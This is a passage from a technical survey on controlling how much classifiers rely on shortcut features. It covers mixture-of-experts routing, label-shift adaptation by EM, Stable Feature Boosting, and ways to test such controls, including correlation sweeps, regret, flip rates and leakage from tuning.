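The table shows average accuracy over five training runs. The ID datasets are MultiNLI, Quora Question Pairs and FEVER. In FEVER, the task is to check a claim against evidence, and phrases such as "did not" in the claim are a shortcut. Each dataset has an OOD test set on which its shortcut often gives the wrong answer.

| Model | MultiNLI | HANS | Quora | PAWS | FEVER | FEVER Symmetric |
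|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 84.4% | 55.2% | 91.5% | 36.7% | 86.7% | 58.5% |
| Experts, router | 84.4% | 59.4% | 91.4% | 34.9% | 87.0% | 58.9% |
| Experts, uniform | 83.0% | 63.6% | 89.1% | 47.0% | 87.6% | 62.2% |
| Experts, pessimistic | 81.0% | 67.2% | 83.8% | 55.7% | 85.3% | 61.8% |

Without control, the mixture is about as accurate as BERT on ID data. Compared with the router, the pessimistic rule raised accuracy by 8 points on HANS and 21 on PAWS, but lowered it by 3 and 8 points on the matching ID data. These results vary a lot between runs, with a standard deviation of 8.5 points on PAWS and 7.3 on Quora. The best average accuracy on PAWS is not far above the 50% expected from random guessing.

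Uniform weighting is less reliable than the table suggests. When Honda and colleagues replaced BERT with a larger language model, DeBERTa, the router scored 66.3% on HANS. The pessimistic rule raised the score to 74.4%, while uniform weighting lowered it to 60.8%.

The designer can tune the whole method on ID data. Honda and colleagues chose the number of experts and the penalty's strength by minimising the classification loss plus the penalty on held-out ID data. On MultiNLI they chose ten experts and a strength of 0.5. ID accuracy alone would not have identified this setting as better than using no penalty, because ID accuracy was practically the same without the penalty, although the pessimistic rule then scored only 60.7% on HANS.

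They also retuned or reran seven other debiasing methods without OOD data. The best scored 63.7% on HANS, and none exceeded BERT's accuracy on PAWS. On FEVER, two methods that adjust for class proportions did about as well as the experts, probably because those proportions differ between its training and test data.

### Do the router weights reveal a shift?

Honda and colleagues suggest that users watch the penalty to decide when to switch the control on or off. The penalty is useful for this because it depends only on the router weights and needs no labels. A high value means the router treats most inputs alike.

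| Dataset | Training data | Held-out ID data | OOD test data |
|---|---|---|---|
| MultiNLI (OOD: HANS) | 0.020 | 0.017 | 0.633 |
| Quora (OOD: PAWS) | 0.002 | 0.003 | 0.329 |
| FEVER (OOD: Symmetric) | 0.010 | 0.136 | 0.082 |

The signal is very clear for HANS and PAWS but reversed for FEVER, where the held-out ID data differ more from the training data than the OOD data do. A user who compared new data with the training data would therefore raise a false alarm on the ID set. Honda and colleagues acknowledge that they don't know how large a change should count as dangerous.

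A more basic problem is that the penalty responds to a change in the inputs, not to a change in the link between shortcut and label. Nearly all pairs in HANS have high word overlap, so the router sends them to the same few experts. It would do the same with a batch of high-overlap pairs for which "entailment" was still the right answer, and switching on the control would then lower accuracy. If the link reversed but the mix of inputs stayed the same, the router weights might not change at all.

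### What the experts capture

The method assumes that the experts respond to at least partly different features. To check this, Honda and colleagues averaged the router weights over sets of examples that share a known shortcut. One or a few experts dominated on HANS and on PAWS. On FEVER, different experts dominated for different phrases, but "did not", "does not" and "to be" all went mainly to the same expert, and no expert dominated for "united states".

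Honda and colleagues think that the experts may miss such phrases because they receive only BERT's final, highly abstract features. They also have no theoretical guarantee that the experts will separate the features in the data, and they checked only shortcuts that were already known. The method doesn't identify what each expert responds to, so someone has to work that out from the examples that the router sends to it.

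### Choosing between the four

| Method | What the designer needs | Adjustable after training? | Networks run per prediction | Evidence when the shortcut misleads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calibrated ensemble | A robust model and labelled ID data | Yes, by adding a weight | Two | Accuracy between the two models |
| Weight interpolation | A pretrained model that can already do the task, and a fine-tuned copy | Yes, with α | One | Doubtful, since the main tests used natural shifts |
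| Introspective distillation | A model with a separate branch for the shortcut | No | One | About as accurate as the OOD teacher |
| Mixture of experts | Labelled ID data | Yes, with three rules | One, with several small last layers | More accurate than standard training, but variable |

The mixture of experts is the only one of the four methods that doesn't need a robust predictor to combine with, so it suits cases where the shortcut is unknown, although its gains are uncertain. If the shortcut is known and one fixed setting must handle both data where the shortcut works and data where it fails, introspective distillation has the best evidence. WiSE-FT takes little enough compute to try on any fine-tuned model, but a gain on sketches or images from new cameras is little evidence that it will help when the background is misleading.

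The simplest way to get continuous control is to keep a standard and a robust model, calibrate both, and let the user set w. Unlike the four methods as tested, this can also use a shortcut whose link to the label has reversed. At w = −1, the user doubles the robust model's log-odds and subtracts the standard model's, which gives c = −1. But this also doubles any error in the robust model's log-odds, and it is far less accurate than the robust model alone if the link has not changed.

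## Setting the reliance from unlabelled test data

To choose how much a classifier should rely on the shortcut, a user needs to know q, the rate at which the shortcut indicates the true label in the new data. Without labels, the user must estimate q using other evidence about the label, such as the core feature. For example, if most of the birds that look like waterbirds now stand on land, the link between bird and background has probably reversed. Two methods use this idea to set the reliance automatically, under different assumptions.

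### Estimating the new proportions

The first section described how Sun and colleagues correct a model's probabilities when the user knows the new proportions of the groups. Their full method, test-time label-shift adaptation, also works when the proportions are unknown. It again assumes that p(x | y, z), the distribution of images x with label y and shortcut value z, stays fixed while the group proportions p(y, z) may change.

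The method estimates the proportions by expectation-maximisation (EM), which alternates between two steps. Let π(y, z) be the current estimate, which starts as the proportions in the training data.

1. For each of the N new images, compute the probability of every group under the current estimate: p(y, z | xₙ) ∝ p_train(y, z | xₙ) × π(y, z) / p_train(y, z).
2. Average these probabilities over the new images to get the next estimate: π(y, z) = (1/N) Σₙ p(y, z | xₙ).

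When the estimate stops changing, the method sums the group probabilities over the shortcut values, p(y | x) = Σ_z p(y, z | x), and predicts the label with the highest total. If the images contain some information that distinguishes the groups, the best estimate is unique and EM finds it.

Sun and colleagues adjust the training loss as if all groups were equally common, so that the network doesn't learn the shortcut in place of the core feature. After training, they multiply the true group proportions back in. They also calibrate the network's probabilities on held-out training data, because EM assumes they are accurate.

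### A batch of four photographs

Suppose the shortcut has two values that the user can observe, the classes are equally common, and the shortcut is equally reliable in both. Then q is the only unknown. For each photograph, let L be the core log-likelihood ratio in favour of the shortcut's label. It is positive if the bird looks like the kind that the background suggests, and negative if it looks like the other kind. Both steps of EM then combine into one formula:

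new q = average of σ(L + ln(q/(1 − q))), where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵗ)

The term inside the average is the probability that the shortcut is right for each photograph. The table applies the formula to four photographs, starting from the training rate of 0.90.

| Core evidence L | Shortcut right, if q = 0.90 | Shortcut right, if q = 0.65 | Shortcut right, if q = 0.38 |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 55% | 20% | 8% |
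| −1 | 77% | 40% | 18% |
| +1 | 96% | 83% | 62% |
| −3 | 31% | 8% | 3% |
| **Average (the next q)** | **0.65** | **0.38** | **0.23** |

In three of the four photographs, the bird contradicts the background. This lowers the estimate, so the background counts for less in the next round, which lowers the estimate again. The next values are 0.15 and 0.10, and the estimate then goes to 0.

The method correctly detects a change, since these four photographs are 28 times as probable at q = 0 as at q = 0.90. But they are only 2.6 times as probable at q = 0 as at q = 0.5, so they are weak evidence that the link is reversed rather than missing. The estimate of zero does not reflect this uncertainty. It implies that the background is always wrong, so the classifier would be certain that the third photograph shows the other kind of bird, even though the core evidence alone gives the background's label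 a probability of 73%. One more photograph with L = +3 would raise the final estimate from 0 to about 0.36.

A prior prevents such extremes. Sun and colleagues describe a version of EM with a Dirichlet prior, which in effect adds imaginary examples to each group's count. With one imaginary example where the shortcut is right and one where it is wrong, the estimate for the four photographs settles at 0.29. With nine right and one wrong, which encodes a belief that the data resemble the training data, it settles at 0.78. These estimates correspond to settings of −0.41 and 0.58 under the second section's formula for the best c. With so few photographs, the prior largely determines whether the classifier uses the shortcut normally or in reverse.

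More data reduces this dependence. In the worked example from the second section, where the core feature is normally distributed with means of ±1, the standard error of the estimate is about 0.67/√N when the true q is 0.5. This is 34 percentage points for 4 examples, 8 for 64 and 3 for 512. With true labels it would be 0.5/√N, so an unlabelled example provides a little over half as much information as a labelled one.

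### Results of label-shift adaptation

The U-shaped curves in the second section, for coloured digits and chest X-rays, came from this method. For the digits, Sun and colleagues estimated the proportions from batches of 64 or 512 images, and the larger batches brought the results closer to those of a version given the true proportions.

The X-rays came from CheXpert, which has 224,316 images of 65,240 patients. In the training data, the patient's sex correctly predicted pleural effusion 95% of the time. Each test distribution had 512 images. The adapted classifier did better than classifiers that ignore sex, and both did better than standard training. The ranking was similar whether the classifier received the raw image or features from a network pretrained on other X-rays. When Sun and colleagues left out calibration, all methods did worse, and adaptation with estimated proportions did much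 worse than adaptation with the true ones. This suggests that poor calibration mainly harms the estimate of the proportions.

These tests suit the method because Sun and colleagues made each test distribution by drawing the groups from one dataset in different proportions. Each group therefore looks the same in training and test, whereas data from another hospital would also come from different machines and patients.

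They also tested on four standard datasets without changing the proportions. The table shows average accuracy on the test set. Balanced subsampling discards training examples until all groups are equally large.

| Dataset | Share of the largest group, training → test | Standard training | Group DRO | Balanced subsampling | Adaptation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 73% → 39% | 93.2% | 93.1% | 93.5% | 95.2% |
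| CelebA | 44% → 49% | 95.9% | 94.7% | 93.4% | 95.6% |
| MultiNLI | 49% → 49% | 82.7% | 81.2% | 72.2% | 82.6% |
| CivilComments | 55% → 65% | 88.0% | 84.5% | 79.6% | 85.0% |

Adaptation helped on Waterbirds, the only dataset with a large change in the proportions. The adjusted training accounts for part of this gain, since the accuracies reported for the four groups without adaptation imply an average of about 94.0%. On CelebA and MultiNLI, where the proportions changed little, adaptation was about as accurate as standard training, as it should be. On CivilComments it was three points less accurate. Sun and colleagues say this is because standard training learned features suited to the majority group, which became even more common.

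Adaptation here aimed to raise average accuracy, and it can reduce accuracy on the rarest groups. On MultiNLI, worst-group accuracy fell from 67.4% with standard training to 56.6% with adaptation. When adaptation correctly detects that the shortcut still works, the classifier will use it and make more errors on the examples where it fails.

The method also needs training data with labels for the shortcut. Sun and colleagues tried removing up to 15/16 of these labels and replacing them with predictions. Average accuracy fell from 95.2% to 95.1% on Waterbirds but from 85.0% to 80.4% on CivilComments, so their claim that accuracy barely drops does not hold on CivilComments.

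### Learning the shortcut from the core feature

*Spuriosity Didn't Kill the Classifier* proposes Stable Feature Boosting, a method that doesn't need anyone to record the shortcut but does need training data from several environments, such as hospitals, in which the shortcut's reliability differs. During training, a network learns two sets of features. One penalty discourages the first set's relation to the label from varying between environments, and another discourages the two sets from depending on each other among examples with the same label. This produces a stable predictor based on the core feature and a second set of features that may contain shortcuts.

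In the new environment, the method uses the stable predictor's outputs as labels, called pseudo-labels, and trains a second predictor to reproduce them from the shortcut features. It can't train the combination of the two predictors on these pseudo-labels, because the stable predictor already reproduces them perfectly and the combination would learn to ignore the shortcut.

The pseudo-labels contain errors, which make the shortcut look less informative than it is. The paper's theorem shows how to correct for this. Let Ŷ be a pseudo-label drawn at random from the stable predictor's probabilities, let ε₀ and ε₁ be its accuracy on classes 0 and 1, and let u be the shortcut feature. Then

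P(Y=1 | u) = [P(Ŷ=1 | u) + ε₀ − 1] / (ε₀ + ε₁ − 1)

The formula requires the core feature and the shortcut to be independent given the label. Within each class, pseudo-labels are then wrong equally often for every shortcut value, so their errors shrink the differences between shortcut values by a known factor. The method estimates ε₀ and ε₁ from the stable predictor's probabilities, without true labels.

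In ColorMNIST, the dataset of coloured digits, for example, shape is right 75% of the time, so a perfect stable predictor gives every digit a probability of 75% or 25%. A pseudo-label drawn from these probabilities is right 62.5% of the time. Suppose colour is now right only 10% of the time.

- Among digits whose colour points to class 1, 40% of the pseudo-labels are 1.
- The correction turns this into (0.40 + 0.625 − 1)/0.25 = 0.10, the true value.

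If shape and colour both point to class 1, the correct combination adds log-odds of +1.10 for shape and −2.20 for colour, so it predicts class 0. Without the correction, colour would contribute only −0.41, so the classifier would predict class 1 and be wrong three times out of four.

The last step combines the two predictors using the log-odds formula from the second section. The paper proves that the result approaches the best possible predictor as the unlabelled data grow, provided that the stable predictor really is stable and is calibrated, its features are independent of the shortcut given the label, and it does better than chance. It doesn't have to be much better than chance, but a weaker predictor needs more data. In the example above, estimating colour's reliability from the stable predictor takes about nine times as many digits as estimating it from true labels.

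*Unifying Invariant and Variant Features for Graph Out-of-Distribution* (2024) applies the same steps to classifying graphs, which are networks of nodes and links.

### Results of Stable Feature Boosting

The next table shows accuracy on ColorMNIST as colour's reliability changes. IRM (invariant risk minimisation) is a training method designed to make a classifier ignore features whose relation to the label varies between environments. "Self-trained" means the whole network continued training on its own predictions for the new data.

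| Method | q = 0.9 | q = 0.7 | q = 0.5 | q = 0.3 | q = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 88.5% | 70.6% | 52.5% | 34.7% | 16.4% |
| Standard, self-trained | 90.0% | 70.1% | 50.1% | 30.1% | 9.9% |
| IRM | 70.3% | 70.2% | 69.9% | 69.7% | 69.6% |
| IRM, self-trained | 89.4% | 68.7% | 63.5% | 67.5% | 87.2% |
| Stable Feature Boosting | 90.5% | 71.0% | 69.2% | 71.2% | 88.7% |

Stable Feature Boosting is close to the ideal 90% at both ends and loses less than a point to IRM in the middle. (The second section's 27.9% for standard training comes from the paper's main comparison, so the two sets of runs evidently differ.)

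Self-training made the standard network worse when the link between colour and label had reversed. Its pseudo-labels came mostly from colour, so further training made it rely entirely on colour. Self-training IRM worked well when colour was very informative in either direction, but lost over six points when colour was useless. A method that learns from pseudo-labels therefore needs to get them from a source that doesn't use the shortcut, and to correct for their errors.

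The paper also measured what each part of the method contributes at q = 0.1. The stable predictor alone scored 70.6%, and adaptation without any correction raised this to 78.0%. Correcting the errors gave 83.4%, and calibrating the stable predictor as well gave 84.9%. Five rounds, each using the improved predictions as new pseudo-labels, gave 88.7%, close to the 89.0% from adapting with true labels, though the theorem doesn't cover repeated rounds.

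The paper chose the training settings using labelled data from the test environment, as earlier work on ColorMNIST had done, and calls this "far from ideal". The adaptation itself used no labels, but a real user wouldn't have the labels needed to choose the stable predictor this way.

The gains on real data are smaller. PACS contains photographs, art, cartoons and sketches of the same seven kinds of object. The paper's classifier was trained on three of these styles and tested on the fourth.

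| Test style | Standard training | Stable predictor only | Stable Feature Boosting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs | 93.0% | 93.7% | 95.8% |
| Art | 79.3% | 78.1% | 80.4% |
| Cartoons | 74.3% | 73.7% | 76.6% |
| Sketches | 65.4% | 69.7% | 71.8% |

Adaptation added two to three points in every style. PACS has no known shortcut with a measured q, so it is unclear how much of this gain comes from using a shortcut correctly. On Camelyon17, the tissue images from several hospitals, standard training scored 90.2% and Stable Feature Boosting 90.3%. According to the paper, IRM didn't improve on standard training there either, so there was little misuse of unstable features to correct. Lowering the learning rate and making fewer passes through the data helped far more, raising standard training's score from about 70% to 90%.

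### What has to stay the same

The two methods need different things to remain constant.

| | Label-shift adaptation | Stable Feature Boosting |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | Must record the shortcut, at least for some examples | Must come from several environments, unless the core feature is known |
| Constant between training and test | How the images in each group look | The probability of the label given the core feature |

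The difference matters when a disease becomes more common. The same signs on an X-ray then indicate the disease with a higher probability, so they are no longer stable in the sense that Stable Feature Boosting requires. Label-shift adaptation allows for this because it estimates the proportions of the labels. *Should Bias be Eliminated?* (2025) names Stable Feature Boosting as the most closely related method and describes it as covering only environments that affect the image. The paper's own model also lets the environment affect the label.

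However, label-shift adaptation can't use a shortcut that nobody recorded. Stable Feature Boosting can even use a feature that was missing from the training data. For example, with a stable predictor of diabetes based on age and genetics, it could learn to use glucose levels that only the new hospital measures.

### Entangled features and unreliable core predictions

Sometimes no amount of unlabelled data can reveal how to use the shortcut. *Spuriosity Didn't Kill the Classifier* proves this with two fair coins, one for the core feature and one for the shortcut. In one world, the label is 1 if both coins show heads. In another, it is 1 if the core coin shows heads and the shortcut coin shows tails. The core coin predicts the label equally well in both worlds, and the unlabelled tosses look the same, but the shortcut has opposite meanings. No method can tell these worlds apart without labels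 or a further assumption.

When the entanglement is milder, the paper argues, without a full proof, that its correction should still usually help, because only differences in the pseudo-labels' errors between shortcut values remain uncorrected. With only unlabelled data, a user cannot check how large these differences are.

An overconfident core predictor can also cancel the benefit. Suppose the core predictor on ColorMNIST, which uses shape, gives probabilities of 90% and 10%, although shape is right only 75% of the time. When colour is right 10% of the time, the method estimates that it is right 25% of the time. The method also gives shape too much weight, so it follows shape whenever shape and reversed colour disagree. Its accuracy stays at 75%, although the correct combination would reach 90%.

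If the core predictor itself uses the shortcut, the error is worse, as the self-trained standard network showed. The same concern applies to most other test-time adaptation methods. *A probabilistic framework for online test-time adaptation* (Corrales and Ríos Insua, 2026) notes that the vast majority rely on entropy minimisation, which adjusts a network until its predictions on the new data are more confident. A network that relies on colour can become more confident by relying on it more.

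Some newer methods of this kind target shortcuts. *Dual Strategies for Test-Time Adaptation* (2026) reports average accuracy 4.54% higher on coloured digits and 1.37% higher on Waterbirds than DeYO, the second-best method in its comparison. A method could raise its average on one test set by ignoring the shortcut, so a higher average is weaker evidence of control than results over a range of q.

### When something other than the link changes

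Both methods can mistake another kind of change for a change in q. In the second section's worked example, suppose a new camera blurs the images, so that the core feature's means shrink from ±1 to ±0.5 while its variance stays at 1. The shortcut is still right 90% of the time.

The core feature is now less reliable, so it contradicts the shortcut more often. Label-shift adaptation wrongly attributes this to a less reliable shortcut and, with plenty of data, estimates q at about 0.77, which lowers c from 1 to about 0.56. But the classifier should rely more on the shortcut when the core feature is weaker, and the best setting is c = 2. Accuracy is about 88% without adaptation and 83% with it. The best setting would give 90%.

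A small labelled sample can expose this error. In 50 labelled images, the user would expect the shortcut to be right about 90% of the time, with a standard error of 4 points, which doesn't fit an estimate of 0.77. Sun and colleagues suggest that their assumption becomes more plausible if z records more sources of variation, such as the type of camera. But each addition increases the number of groups and the amount of data needed to estimate their proportions. They also warn that if labels are measured differently in the new data, the method could absorb that bias.

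### Mixed and drifting batches

EM estimates one set of proportions for the whole batch. If half the images come from a source with q = 0.9 and half from one with q = 0.1, EM will estimate q as about 0.5, and the classifier will not use the shortcut. In the worked example, this gives an accuracy of 84.1%, whereas adapting to each source separately would give 93.0%.

Accuracy is worse on a source that supplies only a small share of the batch. If a tenth of the images come from the source with q = 0.1, the overall rate is 0.82 and c is about 0.69. Accuracy on that tenth is then about 63%, well below the 84.1% of a classifier that ignores the shortcut. If the user knows which hospital or camera each image came from, splitting the batch by source avoids the problem but makes the batches smaller.

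*Hierarchical Adaptive networks with Task vectors for Test-Time Adaptation* (2025) considers batches with spurious correlations and batches with a few outliers from another distribution. It argues that repeatedly adapting the same parameters does not account for the differences between batches.

If q drifts over time, an estimate from a long history is precise but outdated, while one from a short history is noisy. Corrales and Ríos Insua model a classifier's parameters as changing over time and update them as unlabelled data arrive. A user could treat q similarly by using yesterday's estimate as the prior for today's batch. The number of imaginary examples in that prior then determines how quickly the estimate can follow a real change.

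*Multi-Label Test-Time Adaptation with Bayesian Conditional Priors* (2026) already updates such estimates continuously for images that can have several labels. The method tracks how often labels occur together in its past predictions. After predicting a scarf, for example, it would add ln[P(hat | scarf)/P(hat)] to the score for a hat. This resembles the shortcut term λ(s), but it comes from the new data. Because the counts come from the model's own predictions, repeated mistakes can reinforce themselves here too.

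### Groups that are missing from the training data

Label-shift adaptation divides by each group's share of the training data, so it fails if a group is absent. *Unsupervised Domain Adaptation for Binary Classification with an Unobservable Source Subpopulation* (Ying, Jin and colleagues, 2025) extends the approach to this case. The method still assumes that each group looks the same in both datasets, and it also requires the background to be observed in the new data.

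Suppose the training data contain no waterbirds on water. For land backgrounds, both kinds of bird are available, and the method estimates their new proportions much as before. For water backgrounds, every training photograph shows a landbird, so the method looks for new photographs that don't resemble the training ones:

P(landbird | x, water) = b × p_train(x | water) / p_new(x | water)

Here b is the share of landbirds among the new photographs with water backgrounds. A classifier that distinguishes new photographs from training photographs can estimate the ratio on the right. Estimating b requires that some kinds of image occur among photographs of landbirds on water but never among photographs of waterbirds on water. Otherwise, the user has to know how common the missing group is.

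In simulations with one of four groups missing from training, Ying and colleagues' method was more accurate than either applying the original model unchanged or correcting only the label proportions. Both of these simple alternatives ignore the missing group, so the comparison is not very demanding.

In *Distributionally Robust Classification for Multi-Source Unsupervised Domain Adaptation*, Kim, Jo and colleagues (2026) tested a more extreme version. They trained on three of the four groups, and the unlabelled new data contained only the fourth. The table shows accuracy on that group for some of the methods they compared. DANN makes features from the two datasets hard to tell apart, and MCD adjusts the features until two classifiers agree on the new data.

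| Method | Waterbirds | CelebA | Coloured digits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training, no adaptation | 48.4% | 35.5% | 0.9% |
| DANN | 35.8% | 23.5% | 0.9% |
| MCD | 59.0% | 30.7% | 1.9% |
| Kim and colleagues, tuned with some target labels | 87.3% | 85.0% | 7.5% |
| Kim and colleagues, tuned without them | 83.3% | 76.0% | 4.9% |

Many standard adaptation methods did no better than the unadapted model. Kim and colleagues explain that matching the overall look of two datasets can align the backgrounds instead of the birds, and that a model relying on the shortcut produces wrong pseudo-labels.

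Their own method trains ten simple classifiers on random subsets of the training data. It then trains a final classifier on the new images to match the least favourable weighted average of the ten, while allowing for small changes in the image features. The method worked well on CelebA and on Waterbirds, where it used only 56 unlabelled images. On the coloured digits, it still misclassified more than nine images in ten.

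All the new images in this test have the same label, so a classifier that always gave that label would score 100%. A higher score could mean that a method relies less on the background, or only that it answers "waterbird" more often regardless of the image. Distinguishing these explanations would require new data with both labels on both backgrounds. The comparison also omits label-shift adaptation and Stable Feature Boosting.

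## How to test a control over shortcut use

A classifier can score high on data with a reversed shortcut because it ignores the shortcut, uses it in reverse, or has become better at recognising the core feature. A tester can't tell these explanations apart with a single test set, but can do so by varying the agreement rate q, keeping everything else fixed, and running every setting of the control at every q.

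### The correlation sweep

For Waterbirds, the tester can sort labelled test photographs into the four groups and draw test sets from them in different proportions. The size of the test set, the share of waterbirds and the pool of photographs for each group stay the same. Only q changes, for example from 0.95 (aligned with training) through 0.5 (neutral) to 0.05 (reversed). If the control is applied after training, all settings use the same trained network. A control applied during training requires separate networks for each setting, trained with several random seeds to distinguish the control's effect from chance.

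A fixed classifier doesn't have to run on every test set. If q is the same for both labels, then

accuracy at q = q × (accuracy where the shortcut is right) + (1 − q) × (accuracy where it is wrong)

In the second section's worked example, c = 0.5 gives 93.9% accuracy on examples where the shortcut is right and 67.4% where it is wrong, and these two figures determine the accuracy at any q. With 500 test examples where the shortcut is wrong, the 67.4% figure has a standard error of about two points. A full sweep over q is still necessary for methods that adapt to unlabelled test data, because they produce a different classifier at each q, and for AUC, because it compares pairs of examples and isn't linear in q.

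"Neutral" can also mean that the images lack the shortcut, which is a different test. In *A Too-Good-to-be-True Prior to Reduce Shortcut Reliance*, Dagaev, Roads and colleagues (2021) put a short coloured line in the corner of some training photographs. They then tested on the same photographs with the line of the correct class, the line of the wrong class, and no line.

Results for the two kinds of neutral data can differ a lot. In *Mitigating Shortcut Learning via Feature Disentanglement in Medical Imaging*, Müller and Berens (2026) trained networks to detect drusen, which are deposits under the retina, in eye scans, with an artificial image filter as the shortcut. Networks trained the standard way had an AUC of 99% on scans without the filter, 92% when half the scans had it regardless of diagnosis, and 74% when the link between filter and diagnosis was reversed. Testing only on scans without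 the filter would not have revealed the problem.

The slope of accuracy against q shows how the classifier uses the shortcut. Accuracy rises with q if c is positive, stays flat if c is zero, and falls if c is negative. The settings with the steepest rising and falling lines show the control's range. As the user turns the control down, the slope should fall at every step. The drops needn't be equal, but a user needs to know their sizes to choose a setting.

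The tester can also plot each setting's ID accuracy against its accuracy at q = 0.5 and compare this curve with separately trained models. An even simpler baseline is to toss a weighted coin for each input to choose between the standard model and one that ignores the shortcut. Varying the coin's weight gives every point on the straight line between the two models. In the worked example, c = 0.5 has 91.3% ID accuracy and 80.7% accuracy at q = 0.5. A random mix with the same ID accuracy would have 74.5% accuracy at q = 0.5, which is 6.2 points lower.

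### Regret

A setting's regret at a given q is the best accuracy any setting can reach at that q, minus its own accuracy there. The table gives regret in percentage points for the worked example. The last three columns are weighted averages, with the weights listed in the order q = 0.9, 0.5, 0.1.

| Setting | q = 0.9 | q = 0.5 | q = 0.1 | Equal weights | Weights 60/30/10% | Weights 90/10/0% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
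| c = 0 | 8.9 | 0 | 8.9 | 5.9 | 6.2 | 8.0 |
| c = 0.5 | 1.7 | 3.5 | 23.0 | 9.4 | 4.4 | 1.9 |
| c = 1 | 0 | 12.0 | 41.7 | 17.9 | 7.8 | 1.2 |

The best setting is different for each set of weights. As the first section noted, only the weighted average of q matters for ranking fixed settings. Among these three, c = 0 is best when that average is below about 0.63, c = 0.5 is best between 0.63 and 0.83, and c = 1 is best above 0.83. Equal weights give an average of 0.5, so c = 0, which ignores the shortcut, scores best on an equally weighted benchmark in this example. Testers should therefore publish the accuracy at each q so that readers can apply their own weights.

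When a control's setting can change with q, regret has two sources, the control's limited range and errors in estimating q. If the control only covers c = 0 to c = 1, its best settings have no regret at q = 0.9 and q = 0.5 but 8.9 points at q = 0.1, an average of 3.0 across the three. A user who estimates q as 0.7 and sets c = 0.39 loses 2.8 points if q is really 0.9, and 2.1 if it is 0.5. Reporting only the best setting at each q, chosen after seeing the results, leaves out the loss from estimation errors.

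### Measuring reliance directly

The flip rate is the share of predictions that change when someone edits only the shortcut, for example by moving the same bird from water to land. In the worked example, it is 52% at c = 1, 27% at c = 0.5 and zero at c = 0. Accuracy does not always show this difference, since c = 1 and c = 0 both score 84.1% at q = 0.73.

When nobody can edit the images, the slope from the sweep can serve as an estimate of the flip rate. The flip rate equals accuracy where the shortcut is right minus accuracy where it is wrong, if the core feature is independent of the shortcut given the label and the edit always pushes predictions towards the shortcut's label. In *Stable but Wrong*, Zhang, Ren and colleagues (2026) selected chest X-rays so that all patients with enlarged hearts had been X-rayed from the front and all healthy patients from the back. A network scored 97.9%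 on similar data and about 40% after they swapped the directions. If the test sets were otherwise alike, about 58% of its predictions depended on the direction of the X-ray.

However, the flip rate alone is not enough to determine c. It is 52% at both c = 1 and c = −1, so the tester also has to record the direction of the flips. The rate also depends on how clear the core feature is. With core means of ±2 instead of ±1, full use of the shortcut flips only 7% of predictions, because most images are clear enough that the shortcut can't change the answer. Measuring the change in log-odds avoids both problems. In the worked example, switching the shortcut from one value to the other should change the log-odds by 4.39 at c = 1, so dividing the measured change by 4.39 gives c, provided the classifier's probabilities are calibrated.

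### Two studies from 2026

In *Right for the Wrong Reasons? Evaluating Plausibility and Behavioral Change in Explanation-Guided Learning*, Dembinsky, Lucieri and Dengel (2026) measured both accuracy and reliance on the shortcut. They pasted ten kinds of clothing onto photographic backgrounds. The shortcut was a coloured square in the corner, the type of background, or a colour cast over the whole image. To measure reliance, they tested each network on images with only the clothing and on images with only the shortcut, and took the difference between the two accuracies.

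Outlines of the clothing can guide training in several ways. Of those compared, adding copies of the images that showed only the clothing worked best. This raised accuracy on images with random shortcuts by up to 4.8 points on average, and it shifted the classifier's reliance towards the clothing when the shortcut was a square or a strongly correlated background. It helped less with the colour cast, which also covers the clothing.

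Other methods used explanation maps, which show the pixels that most influence a prediction, and penalised the network when its maps highlighted areas outside the clothing. These methods increased the share of the maps' weight on the clothing by up to 14 points but raised accuracy by at most 1.6 points. A better-looking map is therefore weak evidence that a network relies less on the shortcut.

The difference between the two accuracies can also be misleading. One method sometimes lowered accuracy on both shortcut-only and clothing-only images, so the network had lost useful information as well as the shortcut. Neither kind of image resembles the training data, so a network may treat them differently from ordinary images. A flip test avoids this problem because it keeps the rest of the image.

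Müller and Berens compared ten training methods on three datasets in which the shortcut predicted the correct label for 95% of training images. The table shows AUC for two of the tasks. The "recoverable" columns show leakage from the features used for the main task, measured as in the fifth section. Chance is 50%. Rebalancing repeats rare combinations of label and shortcut until all combinations are equally common. Adversarial training penalises features that reveal the shortcut. The last two methods split the features into one part for the label and one for the shortcut, and penalise statistical dependence between the parts.

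| Method | X-rays, no link | X-rays, reversed | Sex recoverable | Digits, no link | Digits, reversed | Line thickness recoverable |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 79% | 46% | 85% | 95% | 88% | 80% |
| Rebalancing | 88% | 84% | 67% | 97% | 97% | 84% |
| Adversarial | 83% | 64% | 69% | 97% | 96% | 59% |
| Distance correlation, with rebalancing | 88% | 85% | 54% | 98% | 98% | 52% |
| Mutual information | 88% | 85% | 52% | 96% | 98% | 48% |

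Rebalancing did almost as well as the best methods on both tasks. On the digits, its features still revealed the line thickness 84% of the time, but its AUC was the same with a reversed link as with none. Leakage isn't the same as reliance, as the fifth section explained. Müller and Berens still count the leakage as a weakness that AUC doesn't show, and it could matter if someone later retrains the final layer.

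None of the test sets was built to match the 95% link in training, so the comparison doesn't show how much performance each method loses when that link stays the same. Each method also ran at only one chosen strength, so the comparison tests debiasing but not control over how much a classifier relies on a shortcut.

The benefit of debiasing depended strongly on how often the shortcut was right in training. On the digits, no method helped much on reversed data when the shortcut was right for up to 85% of training examples. Most methods gained 5 to 10 points at 95%, and the best gained 25 to 30 at 98%. On the X-rays, several methods helped even at 70% to 85%.

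Lee, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Improving Evaluation of Debiasing in Image Classification*, found the same dependence on the strength of the link for three methods that receive no information about the shortcut. When 0.5% of the coloured training digits were exceptions to the link between colour and digit, these methods scored 60% to 67% on a balanced test set, compared with 35% for standard training. When 20% were exceptions, standard training scored 92.8% and all three methods scored lower. Tests of a control should therefore include weak links in training as well as very strong ones.

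### How tuning leaks the answer

Suppose a researcher tunes c in the worked example on validation data with q = 0.1 and then tests on similar data. Tuning selects c = −1, which scores 93.0%. If another researcher tunes the same classifier on data like the training set, tuning selects c = 1, which scores 51.3% on the same test. The 42-point difference comes entirely from knowing q.

Teney, Kafle and colleagues (2020), in *On the Value of Out-of-Distribution Testing*, found this leak throughout the work on VQA-CP, the dataset of questions about images in which common training answers are rare in the test set. They identified three practices that defeat the purpose of the test:

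- Many methods exploited the way the dataset was built, for instance by avoiding the answer that was most common in training for that type of question.
- The dataset has no official validation set, so many researchers chose settings and stopping points by accuracy on the test set.
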